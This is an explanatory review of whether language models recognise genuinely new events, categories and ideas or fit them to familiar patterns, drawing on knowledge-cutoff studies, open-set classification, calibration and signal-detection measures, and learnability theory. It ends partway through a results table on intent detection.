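# Can language models recognise genuinely new developments, or do they fit them to familiar patterns?

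## What it means to recognise something as new

A large language model learns patterns from a large collection of text and uses them to produce text. The collection ends on some date, but people use the model for months or years afterwards. During that time, new events, categories and ideas reach it through users' questions and the documents it processes. How far people can rely on the model for news, research or early warning depends partly on whether it recognises that something is new or treats it as another case of something familiar.

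The suspension of two Claude models in June 2026 is a good test case. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later it suspended access to both to comply with export controls from the US Department of Commerce. The Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The training text of another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, ends before these events. Suppose a user describes the suspension to Opus 5, with web search turned off, and asks whether it happened. The user's description is true, but the model cannot check it.

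The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced a notice from Opus 5's system prompt, the text that Anthropic places before each conversation. The notice lists the dates and instructs the model to confirm the events "accurately and matter-of-factly" and not to deny the suspension. This is evidence that Anthropic thought a wrong answer likely enough to guard against, but not that Opus 5 ever gave one, though denials by other systems have been documented.

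### Four responses to a true report

Without the notice, the answer could go roughly four ways. The examples are invented.

- Recognising the event as new: the model answers that the suspension would fall after its training text, that it has no record of it, and that export controls on a commercial chatbot would be unusual enough to look up.
- Force-fitting, which means giving a new thing the label or explanation of a familiar one without saying that the fit is poor: the model explains the loss of access as a routine outage, or as part of the older US restrictions on exporting computer chips.
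- False dismissal, which means treating a real development as an error, a fabrication, fiction or a test: the model answers that no such products exist and that the user has fallen for a hoax.
- Uncritical acceptance, which means adopting a report whether or not it is true: the model agrees at once and adds some plausible detail about the negotiations.

A model that accepts every report will give the correct answer about the real suspension. To distinguish it from a model that evaluates reports, experimenters also need to test a false one, such as a claim that the Department never lifted the controls. Similarly, a model that calls every surprising report a hoax will do very well on a test made up of hoaxes, so the test needs surprising reports that are true. It also needs ordinary events, such as routine outages, to detect a model that labels every event unprecedented.

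Developers often want models to take a more cautious approach than any of these and withhold judgement. In an April 2026 entry on *System Prompts*, the page where Anthropic publishes its standing instructions, the company tells Claude Opus 4.7 to avoid "agreeing with or denying claims" about anything after January 2026, because the model cannot verify them without search, and to direct the user to web search. This is sensible advice, and a model that follows it will rarely dismiss a true report. But a model can follow it by checking only the date, and would then give the same reply about a routine by-election as about an unprecedented event.

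### Three things called novelty

The word "new" can describe an instance, a category, or an idea or explanation. A new instance is an event of a familiar kind, such as an election result that the model has not seen. A new category is a kind that the model was neither trained on nor given to choose from. A new idea or explanation is a different account of things that may all be familiar.

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how machine-learning systems cope when the data change, describes a classifier trained to sort pictures into cats and dogs. If its training pictures had dogs sitting in front of grass and it is then given a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, the input has changed but the right answer is still "dog". The survey calls this covariate shift. If the classifier is given a fox, which looks a good deal like a dog,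 neither label is correct. This is semantic shift, where the existing categories no longer cover all the inputs. The dog in the raincoat is a new instance, though many new instances involve no shift in the data, and the fox is a new category. The example can be extended to the remaining kind, a new explanation. The first person to propose that dogs and foxes descend from a common ancestor explained familiar animals in a new way, without adding any animal or picture.

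Success with new instances is weak evidence that a model can recognise new categories or new ideas, because the shortcuts that work for instances don't work for the others. A model can spot new instances by comparing the date in a report with the date its training text ended. It can often handle them well too, because they fit a familiar pattern with one fact missing, such as the name of an election's winner. Dates don't help with a new category. To notice one, a model has to detect that all its existing categories fit badly, which is hard when one of them fits fairly well. To recognise a new idea, it has to compare the idea with what people have already proposed, including proposals in quite different words. Wording can mislead it by making an old idea in fresh vocabulary look new, or a new idea built from familiar terms look old.

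The export-control case was plainly a new instance to Opus 5, but it is arguable whether it was also a new category. Export controls on technology were familiar, while using them to switch off a chatbot already in public use was much less so. A model could recognise from the date that the event was new and still put it in the wrong category.

### Training, cutoffs and search

A model has an end date because of how developers build it. In the main stage, pretraining, the program processes text broken into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. After an enormous number of repetitions, the weights hold a great deal of information about grammar, facts and styles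 of argument. Because this procedure rewards continuing text the way past text continued, there is some reason to expect models to favour familiar patterns.

Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning the model learns to imitate example dialogues, and in later stages developers optimise it for the answers that people or other AI systems prefer. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes an influential view that these stages add little knowledge and mainly teach format and style. If so, most of what a model has learned about the world comes from pretraining. Post-training can still teach the model when to decline a question, which makes its cutoff harder to measure.

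A knowledge cutoff is the date after which a model's training data contains little or no text. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a cutoff of June 2026 for all four of its latest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists 30 April 2026. Someone using one of these models in early December is therefore using a model whose training text ended five to seven months earlier.

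A single cutoff date is a simplification. Anthropic's documentation for an earlier model, *Claude Fable 5.1*, lists a training data cutoff and a separate "reliable knowledge cutoff", the point up to which the model's knowledge is most complete and dependable. Both dates are June 2026 for that model, but they can differ widely. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models on 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, scored each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with a reference answer, and used a statistical method to find the dates at which the scores dropped. For Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025 with a declared cutoff of January 2025, the average score dropped twice, from 1.25 to 0.93 after February 2023 and then to 0.05 after December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the earlier drop marks the end of one phase of training and that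 a later phase added more recent text selectively, but this is a guess, since the developer has not described the process. The model also declined nearly half of the questions from the middle period, so some of the drop may come from caution taught in post-training rather than from missing text.

Asking a model for its cutoff does not reliably give the right date. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, but its scores dropped in September 2023 and OpenAI had declared a date in mid-2024. This uncertainty affects every experiment on events after the cutoff ("post-cutoff events"). If researchers set the date too early, a correct answer about a supposedly new event may come from memory, and if they set it too late, what looks like failed recall may be the model's first exposure to the event.

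A model can be given newer text through retrieval, in which a surrounding program fetches documents that seem relevant and adds them to the model's input, or through web search, in which the model can send queries itself. This helps greatly with missing facts but less with recognising that something is new, because someone or something still has to decide that a search is necessary. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B, indirectly, whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers calls for intervention. The model relied on older, less protective US thresholds and expressed no doubt. In February 2024, a few months after the model's probable cutoff, the European Union had set its limit at exactly that value. Nothing in the question suggested that the rules had changed, so a model with a search tool might well not have used it.

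Search also returns false reports along with true ones, and the model has to tell them apart even though its training text covers neither. Even when it retrieves a true report and accepts it as true, it can misclassify the development. Retrieval replaces the problem of having no information with the problem of judging it, and the model can still force-fit new developments to familiar patterns or accept reports uncritically.

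### Closed and open sets

Classification researchers have a precise version of the fox problem. In closed-set classification, a system must assign each item to one of a fixed list of classes. In open-set classification, or open-set recognition, it must also reject items that belong to none of them. *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems* (Erlygin and Zaytsev, 2026) describes the standard method. The system turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that similar texts have similar vectors. It compares a text's vector with a typical vector for each known class and takes the highest similarity as its score. If the score reaches a threshold, the system assigns the text to the closest class. Otherwise it rejects the text as unknown.

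A closed-set system lacks the threshold, so it always assigns the closest class. For example, a phone assistant that knows only four requests (ride-hailing, traffic, weather and account balance) will classify a question about tax law as one of them, probably account balance. Similarly, an experiment that gives a language model a list of labels without a "none of these" option makes force-fitting part of the task.

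A system that uses a threshold can make three kinds of error, for which Erlygin and Zaytsev use the usual names. It can accept an unknown item as known (false acceptance), reject a known item as unknown (false rejection), or accept a known item but give it the wrong class (misidentification). A false acceptance here is a case of force-fitting, not of believing a false report. Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. Nobody explicitly sets such a threshold in a chatbot, but it answers as if it had one, and much of the disagreement over what models can recognise is about where that threshold lies.

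### Confidence and ranking

Many studies ask a model for a degree of confidence as well as an answer. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the answers prove right: of the answers given with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. The usual summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

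ECE = Σ (n(b) / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n(b) is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, and acc(b) and conf(b) are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 45 (75%) right. It gives another 40 at 60% confidence and gets 24 (60%) right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

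A model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) and still be unable to tell new items from old ones. If half the items in a test are new, a model that answers "50% likely to be new" every time has an ECE of zero. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, makes the same point about factual questions, where a model is perfectly calibrated if it is wrong exactly as often as its confidence implies.

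The complementary measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a detector scores a random positive case, here a new item, above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If three new items have novelty scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two familiar items have 0.5 and 0.2, the new item scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The curve plots the share of new items flagged against the share of familiar items flagged as the threshold loosens, and the area under it equals the chance just described. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it is unaffected by how well the stated confidence matches actual accuracy or by where the threshold is set in practice.

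A single measure is not enough to compare models, because the two measures can disagree about which model is better, and measures of ranking can disagree among themselves. Cacioli tested three small open models on trivia questions. Of the two tuned to follow instructions, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had the lower calibration error (0.089 against 0.112), but Mistral-7B-Instruct did better on a formula-based measure of how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Cacioli concludes that Mistral separates them better. That conclusion seems premature, because AUROC, another ranking measure, was higher for Llama in the same experiment (0.77 against 0.71), and Cacioli warns that the Mistral estimate depends on how one bins the scores.

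### Sensitivity and threshold

Often the model does not score items in a way that lets them be ranked, but only flags each one as new or not. Two rates then describe its behaviour. The hit rate is the share of new items it flags as new, and the false-alarm rate is the share of familiar items it flags as new. Neither rate means much alone, because a system that flags every item as new has a perfect hit rate.

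Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for the study of perception, separates two things that these rates mix together. Sensitivity is how well a detector tells new from familiar. The threshold, which the literature also calls the criterion, is how much evidence the detector needs before it raises a flag. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas, with H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate:

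d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity is d′, and zero means that the detector cannot tell the two kinds of item apart. The criterion is c, which is negative for a detector that flags readily and positive for one that flags reluctantly. Here are two imaginary detectors:

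| Detector | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.25 | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| Reluctant | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.84 | 1.09 | 0.29 |

The two detectors tell new from old almost equally well and differ mainly in how readily they flag something as new, even though the eager detector has a much higher hit rate. Making the eager detector stricter shows this. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), which applies the same theory to chatbots' refusals of unsafe requests, relates the hit rate H to the false-alarm rate F for a detector of fixed sensitivity d′: H = Φ(z(F) + d′), where Φ is the inverse of z. If the eager detector cut its false-alarm rate to 0.20, its hit rate would fall to about 0.57, close to the reluctant detector's 0.60.

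The threshold still matters a great deal in practice. Among 1,000 reports of which 10 describe something new, the eager detector flags 603, including 9 of the 10. The reluctant one flags 204, including 6 of the 10. Which is better depends on how much harm a miss does and on who has to check the flagged reports.

Real models show the same pattern. Dong and colleagues tested models on when to call a software tool, and gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had nearly identical accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma rarely calls the tool even when it should, while Phi calls it on most examples, including many where it should not. The researchers could also shift a model's threshold by altering its internal activity, with no significant change in sensitivity. So a model that seldom flags anything as new may need only a different threshold, whereas one with low sensitivity needs a better signal for distinguishing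 new developments from familiar ones.

The formulas assume that the evidence for new items varies by the same amount as the evidence for familiar items. Cacioli found that this assumption failed in all 42 conditions of the trivia experiment, so small differences in d′, such as 1.03 versus 1.09, should be ignored.

A model can also have the information it needs for a judgement but not use it properly in its answer, and no change of threshold can repair that. Laubrock asked models whether German texts came from a person or an AI. In a pilot, Claude Opus 4.6 labelled at most 14% of its own chat messages as AI-written, yet its confidence ratings separated AI messages from human ones with an AUROC of between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the prompt. That looks like a badly placed threshold. But in the main study, on six open models, simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity separated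 the two kinds of text well, while the models' answers often ranked them the wrong way round. Authorship is a different judgement from novelty, but a model that answers wrongly about something new may likewise have registered something that its answer did not use.

*One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) comes closest to a direct test on recent news. It used 975 news passages in groups of five, with one invented article in each group. The genuine news dated from February to July 2026, a period of which the four models tested had shown no knowledge. Each model saw one passage at a time, together with the date, and had to decide whether it was fabricated. The models flagged 98% of the invented articles, but also 46% of the genuine news. This rate of false dismissal ranged from 20% for GLM-5.3 Flash to 68% for Claude Sonnet 5.

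Zhang and Stadie conclude that a model asked in this way cannot tell a fabricated article from genuine news. Their figures support a narrower conclusion, that the models can distinguish the two but are strongly biased towards calling an article fabricated. If the models are treated as a single detector, their pooled rates give a d′ of about 2.1, twice that of the imaginary detectors above. When the researchers told the models that exactly one of five passages was fabricated, the models picked it out in 94% of groups, where guessing would give 20%. As the researchers point out, no forecasting system has that information in practice.

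It is less clear what the models were responding to. Another language model had written the invented articles. The researchers screened them for style, but a detector of machine-written text still placed about a third of those on stocks outside the normal range for genuine news. Some of the 94% may therefore reflect prose style rather than a judgement about whether the event was plausible, and better-written articles reporting the same invented facts could lower the figure.

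## Theory: why models may favour the familiar, and the limits of any novelty detector

Zhang and Stadie's models had a strong tendency to call genuine news fabricated, but the experiment could not show why. Theory offers several possible reasons, which predict different behaviour. Research on classifiers suggests that models will force new developments into familiar categories, while research on how developers grade models suggests that they will guess confidently. A model can also be reasoning correctly when it disbelieves a true report.

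### Open space

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, defined the problem of unknown classes mathematically. Their example is a system that learns to recognise dogs from pictures of dogs, frogs and birds. It turns each picture into a vector, a point in a space, and draws a boundary with the dogs on one side and the frogs and birds on the other. Even if the boundary separates these three animals perfectly, the system also labels anything else that falls on the dogs' side "dog", such as a raccoon, however far it lies from any dog in the training pictures.

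Open space is the region far from all the training examples. Open-space risk is the share of the space labelled "dog" that is open:

R(open) = (volume of open space labelled "dog") / (total volume labelled "dog")

If the training dogs occupy 2 units of space and the system labels 100 units "dog", the risk is 98/100, or 0.98. Scheirer and colleagues train their classifier to minimise a combination of this risk and its errors on the training data. They add a second boundary behind the dogs, so the system accepts only the slab between the two boundaries. However, a tighter slab also rejects more of the unusual dogs, such as the one in a raincoat.

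### Why softmax has no room for the unknown

Most neural-network classifiers end in a function called softmax, which converts a score s for each class into a probability:

p(k) = e^s(k) / Σ e^s(j)

The sum runs over the known classes, so their probabilities always add up to 1 and nothing is left for "something else". Suppose a classifier has three labels for news about online services. A familiar report gets scores of 2, 1 and 0. A report that fits none of the labels gets −8, −9 and −10. The scores are invented:

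| Label | Familiar report: score | New report: score | Softmax, both reports | Separate test, familiar report | Separate test, new report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | 2 | −8 | 67% | 88% | 0.03% |
| Cyberattack | 1 | −9 | 24% | 73% | 0.01% |
| Price change | 0 | −10 | 9% | 50% | 0.005% |

Softmax gives both reports the same probabilities because it depends only on the differences between scores, so its output doesn't show that every label fits the new report very badly. The last two columns keep that information by applying 1/(1 + e^−s) to each class's score separately. Erlygin and Zaytsev describe a text classifier, Deep Open Classification, that makes this substitution to reduce open-space risk. The substitution helps only if new items get low scores for every class.

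Models often fail to recognise something new. Bendale and Boult (2016), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, tried rejecting any picture whose highest softmax probability was low. This helped somewhat, but it only rejects uncertain predictions, and only a small fraction of pictures from unknown classes make a network uncertain. Softmax gave probabilities of 0.98 and 1.00 to two artificial images built to trigger a particular label.

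Bendale and Boult's alternative, OpenMax, compares the whole pattern of scores with the average pattern for the class. A real picture of a hammerhead also raises the scores for other sharks and for whales, but an image built to trigger one label generally doesn't raise the scores for related classes. OpenMax gave both artificial images a probability of 0.00 for their false labels. However, an unfamiliar species of shark may match the hammerhead pattern closely enough to be accepted as one.

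Confidence can even grow with distance from the training data. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) studied networks built from ReLU units, a common component that replaces negative numbers with zero. They proved that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number makes such a network give some label a probability arbitrarily close to 1. Far from the data, the label scores change linearly, so the gaps between them keep widening. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the top label a probability of 67%, while scores of 20, 10 and 0 give it 99.995%. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding an extra class stops confidence from rising this way. But the original theorem requires inputs that can grow without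 limit. It doesn't directly cover images, whose pixels have a maximum brightness, and text has no obvious equivalent of multiplying an input by a large number.

Adding an "unseen" class helps less with new things that resemble familiar ones. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that a classifier learns only the features that separate its own classes. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A detector that measured distance in the network's internal features reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing, because training had not required the network to learn how cats differ from dogs. Li and colleagues argue that larger models, more data and an added "unseen" class do not fix this problem.

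It is less clear how far the argument applies to language models. Their training text describes foxes, dogs and the differences between them, so training encourages them to learn far more distinctions than a three-class network does. Their softmax also assigns probabilities to tokens rather than to kinds of event, so they can output "none of these". The classifier results apply most directly when an experimenter makes a model choose from a fixed list.

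### Improbable is not the same as new

A generative model learns to produce data rather than classify it, and many such models assign a probability, or likelihood, to any possible input. A language model does this for text by multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens. Low likelihood seems like a natural sign that an input is new.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this idea on images and found cases where unfamiliar images received higher likelihoods than familiar ones. They trained a model called Glow on small photographs of animals and vehicles, and measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where fewer bits mean higher likelihood. Glow averaged 3.46 bits on other photographs from the same collection, but only 2.39 on pictures of house numbers, which were not in its training data. Each picture contains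 3,072 values, so the house numbers took about 3,300 fewer bits per picture. A model trained on house numbers did not give the photographs higher likelihood. The
 original effect also appeared in PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from earlier ones much as a language model predicts tokens.

*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the problem arises particularly when the unfamiliar data are "simpler" than the training data. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time shows how this can happen. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, yet that sequence would come up only about once in 38,000 attempts. Typical sequences contain around ten tails, and each is less probable than 100 heads.

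Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore proposed testing whether an input's likelihood is typical of the training data, so that an unusually high value also counts as a warning. Their test caught several of the difficult cases, but not all. These experiments used images, but likelihood could mislead with text too. A report on a routine council election full of unfamiliar names could easily get a lower likelihood than a bland paragraph announcing something without precedent.

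### What a detector can learn from known examples

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) investigated when any detection method could succeed, whatever score it uses. In their framework, the learner trains only on known data. Detection is learnable if, as the number of examples grows, the learner's error approaches the lowest achievable error for every combination of known and new data within a stated range.

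Novelty detection is not learnable if the range of cases includes every possible combination of known and new data, because the same input could then be either known or new. For example, "The government has suspended the service" could describe a routine event or an unprecedented one. The best decision in such cases depends on how common new items are, and known data contain no information about that.

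A detector can still fail even when familiar and new reports do not overlap. Suppose it has trained on a thousand reports and then receives one unlike any of them. This could be a rare report of a familiar kind that was missing from the sample, or it could be something new. The thousand reports are consistent with both, so whichever way the detector decides, it will be wrong in one of the two cases. Fang and colleagues proved an impossibility result of this sort for detectors of limited flexibility. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that the impossibility remains without that restriction, even if the number of examples needed may vary from case to case.

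They also found conditions under which detection works. If new data always lie more than some known distance from known data, a detector can accept everything within that distance of a training example and reject the rest. It will never accept a new item, and it will reject fewer known ones as examples accumulate. But hard cases like the fox may lie too close to the dogs for this guarantee to apply.

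Another approach is to assume the missing information. Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev (2026), in *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition*, reserve some prior probability for unknown classes and spread it evenly over the space of possible items. Suppose they reserve 10% and give three known classes 30% each. If an item is 100 times more probable under the even spread than under each known class, the chance that it is unknown rises to 92%. But suppose the item is a fox, foxes are not a known class, and dogs are. If the fox is 20 times more probable under the dog class than under the even spread, and has negligible probability under the other two classes, the chance that it is unknown falls to below 2%. Erlygin and colleagues also note the reverse error, in which a badly corrupted item from a known class can look new because it is far from every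 known class.

These theorems show that no detector that learns only from known examples can be guaranteed to recognise every kind of novelty. A language model can also use other information, including dates and explicit statements that something has never happened before, so it could still be a useful detector.

### The incentive to guess

Unlike a closed-set classifier, a language model can write "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining makes some false statements unavoidable for a well-calibrated model, and that the way models are later graded rewards guessing over admitting ignorance.

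Their pretraining argument connects producing statements with judging them. One can use any language model as a judge by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's rate of producing errors is then bounded:

error rate ≥ 2 × (misjudgement rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The misjudgement rate comes from a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random plausible errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures one kind of miscalibration, which pretraining tends to keep small. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is only 1/364. If the training text contains no clue to the right date, the misjudgement rate is high, and so is the error rate.

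For arbitrary facts like birthdays, a model's error rate should be at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. This builds on Alan Turing's estimate that the chance of the next observation being of an unseen kind is about the share of past observations that are the only one of their kind. If 5 reports in 100 are the only one of their kind, about 5% of further reports from the same source should be of unseen kinds. A system can therefore estimate how much novelty to expect without being able to identify any particular new item. The estimate also assumes that the source stays the same, which is doubtful for the world after a knowledge cutoff.

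Grading can also encourage guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns an average of 0.1 points, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for abstaining. The researchers propose stating a confidence target t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With a target of 90%, the deduction is 9 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then earns an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 points, so the model scores better by abstaining.

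The incentive should lead a model to give a confident verdict on surprising news, but which verdict depends on the graded questions. The best guess is to call the news a hoax if most surprising claims in those questions are false, and to agree with it if most are true.

Other writers accept that this incentive exists and add further causes. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that the incentive also comes from human raters, who often prefer confident and fluent answers, and from language models that grade other models. If that is right, fixing the benchmarks would leave much of the incentive in place. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites both the account of Kalai and colleagues and a stronger one by Xu and colleagues, who proved that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. It also cites contrary evidence that larger models are reasonably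 calibrated on multiple-choice questions and can evaluate their own answers. Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable, because a system could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise reply "I don't know". Such a system would never hallucinate, though it would be a poor language model.

The grading argument seems sound, but it rests on an analysis of scoring rules rather than an experiment that trained models under different ones. The incentive to guess clearly doesn't always determine what a model does, since Claude Sonnet 4 declined many of the questions in the cutoff tests. Search doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still raises the expected score whenever a search finds no clear answer.

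### When disbelief is rational

A model that doubts a true report may simply be weighing the evidence properly. Suppose the prior odds of an event are 1 in 10,000, and a source is 900 times likelier to report it if it happened than if it did not. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 900 for each independent report:

| Independent reports | Odds that the event happened | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 10,000 | 0.01% |
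| 1 | 900 to 10,000 | 8% |
| 2 | 810,000 to 10,000 | 99% |

After one report from a very good source, the model should still give the event a probability of only 8%. After a second, independent report, it should be nearly certain that the event happened. If the second outlet merely copied the first, the probability should stay at 8%. A single false dismissal is therefore weak evidence of a defect, but if a model still gives the event a low probability after several independent reports, that needs another explanation.

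One possibility is a third hypothesis, that all of this is staged: the conversation is a test, and someone has written the search results to match. Reasoning by Google's Gemini about a simulated present has taken roughly this form. Suppose staging starts out ten times as probable as the event, at 10 in 10,000, and that a stager would supply each report as reliably as the real world would:

| Independent reports | No event, ordinary sources | Event happened | All staged |
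|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 45% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 9% | 91% |

Each report multiplies both the odds of the event and the odds of staging by 900, so their ratio stays at 1 to 10 however many reports arrive. The probability of the event can therefore never exceed 1 in 11, and more reports mainly raise the probability that it was staged.

The starting figure is not absurd for a system that developers constantly test with artificial material, but the assumption about the reports is weak. A stager who could have chosen any of a thousand equally odd events would have had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of choosing this one. If a real event would certainly have produced the report, applying that factor once turns odds of 10 to 1 in favour of staging into 100 to 1 against. A model can also look for evidence that would be hard to fake, such as consistent details on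 unrelated pages that it chose itself. Without either step, the model can explain any report equally well as staged, so it cannot learn from its sources.

### The case for learning from context

The opposing view is that a language model isn't limited to a fixed set of classes. Unlike Scheirer and colleagues' dog recogniser, which cannot output "raccoon", a language model combines tokens into sentences that nobody has written before. It computes each token's probability from everything in its input, so a definition or a news report in the prompt changes what it writes next without changing its weights, an effect researchers call in-context learning. For example, a model given a paragraph about an invented animal can compare the animal with a fox and explain why it is neither a cat nor a dog.

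Kalai and colleagues give a small example of how working through the input can help. When they asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 gave 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and gave the correct answer, 1.

This is a good objection to treating language models as large dog recognisers. But the question specified what R1 should count, and the paragraph about the animal describes it as unfamiliar. Describing a new thing once someone has pointed it out is easier than noticing it unprompted in a stream of ordinary reports. A model could be excellent at describing new things but poor at noticing them, in which case both views would be partly right.

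### Predictions that separate the two views

The two views make different predictions about several experiments:

| Experiment | If the model fits inputs to familiar classes | If the model works from context |
|---|---|---|
| Add a "none of these" option | It rarely uses the option for items that resemble a known class | It uses the option whenever the description shows a mismatch |
| Define a new category in the prompt | Its answers drift back to the nearest familiar category | It applies the definition even where a familiar category looks similar |
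| Make new items more like familiar ones, with equally clear descriptions | Errors rise steeply | Errors stay roughly level |

Testing whether a model's disbelief is rational requires varying the evidence. A model that weighs sources properly should become much more confident in a claim after a second independent report, but hardly more confident after a copy of the first. A model that suspects staging should not change its view because of further reports, but should update on a check that would be hard to fake. Both tests need false reports as well as true ones.

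These predictions depend on the prior odds that a particular model in effect assigns to a surprising event or to staging, and on how closely real developments resemble the familiar ones they might be mistaken for. We cannot derive either from theory. The impossibility theorems concern the worst case, and actual news may be much easier to judge or nearly as hard. Theory also cannot identify the cause of a single wrong answer, because low prior odds, a habit of guessing and a suspicion of staging can each lead a model to answer "hoax".

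## Classification experiments: what models do with items that fit no given category

If a language model fits items to familiar classes, it should rarely reject an item that resembles one of the available labels. Researchers have mostly studied rejection through intent detection, the task of sorting requests to a service by what the user wants. For example, a phone assistant makes an error if it files a question about tax law under "account balance" when it should recognise that the question fits none of its categories.

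### Hiding some of the classes

The usual dataset is CLINC150, a collection of short requests that covers 150 intents in 10 subject areas. It also has a set of out-of-scope requests that match none of the 150. Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Ellipsoid-Based Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Classification*, follow the standard design:

1. Pick a quarter, half or three quarters of the intents at random. These are the known classes.
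2. Remove all requests with other intents from the training data.
3. Train a classifier on the rest.
4. Test it on requests of every kind, treating everything outside the known classes as one extra class, "unknown".
5. Repeat with other random choices and average the results.

With a quarter of the intents known, about four fifths of the 5,700 test requests are unknown, so a system that rejected everything would be right 80% of the time. For this reason researchers also report F1, which combines precision (the share of items given a label that deserve it) and recall (the share of items deserving a label that get it):

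F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The overall score is the average of the F1 scores for each class. On a scale of 0 to 100, a system that labels every item as unknown scores 89 on the unknown class and 0 on each of the 38 or so known classes, so its average is about 2.

According to *Agentic Clustering* (2026), two earlier papers on grouping CLINC150 requests with language models excluded the out-of-scope requests, so their scores don't measure force-fitting.

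### How one rejection method works

Zou and colleagues draw a closed boundary around each known intent and reject any request that falls outside. They start with BERT, a small language model from 2018, which turns each request into a vector of 768 numbers. Further training pulls requests with the same intent together and pushes different intents apart. The centre c of an intent is the average of its training vectors, and Δ is their average distance from that centre. A request with vector z lies inside the boundary if

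‖A(z − c)‖ ≤ Δ

Each intent has its own matrix A, which stretches or shrinks distances by different amounts in different directions. If A left all distances unchanged, the boundary would be a ball of radius Δ. In general it is an ellipsoid that is longer in directions where the intent's requests vary more.

Suppose that Δ is 1 in two dimensions, and that A halves horizontal distances and doubles vertical ones. A request 1.5 units to the right of the centre has an adjusted distance of 0.75, so the system accepts it. A request 0.8 units above the centre has an adjusted distance of 1.6, so the system rejects it, although it is closer to the centre. A ball of radius 1 would give the opposite result in both cases.

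Training adjusts A using two opposing penalties. The first applies when a training request falls outside its own intent's boundary, and it pushes the boundary out. The second pulls the boundary in, using examples of unknown requests. The system has no real ones, so it makes artificial ones by blending the vectors of three requests, each with a different intent. The second penalty is large for a blend inside the boundary and fades with distance outside it. To classify a new request, the system finds the nearest centre and checks whether the request is inside that intent's ellipsoid. If not, it labels the request "unknown".

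| Method, on CLINC150 | F1, a quarter of intents known | F1, three quarters known |
|---|---|---|
| Reject if the top softmax probability is below 0.5 | 51.4 | 84.3 |
| OpenMax | 64.9 | 74.6 |
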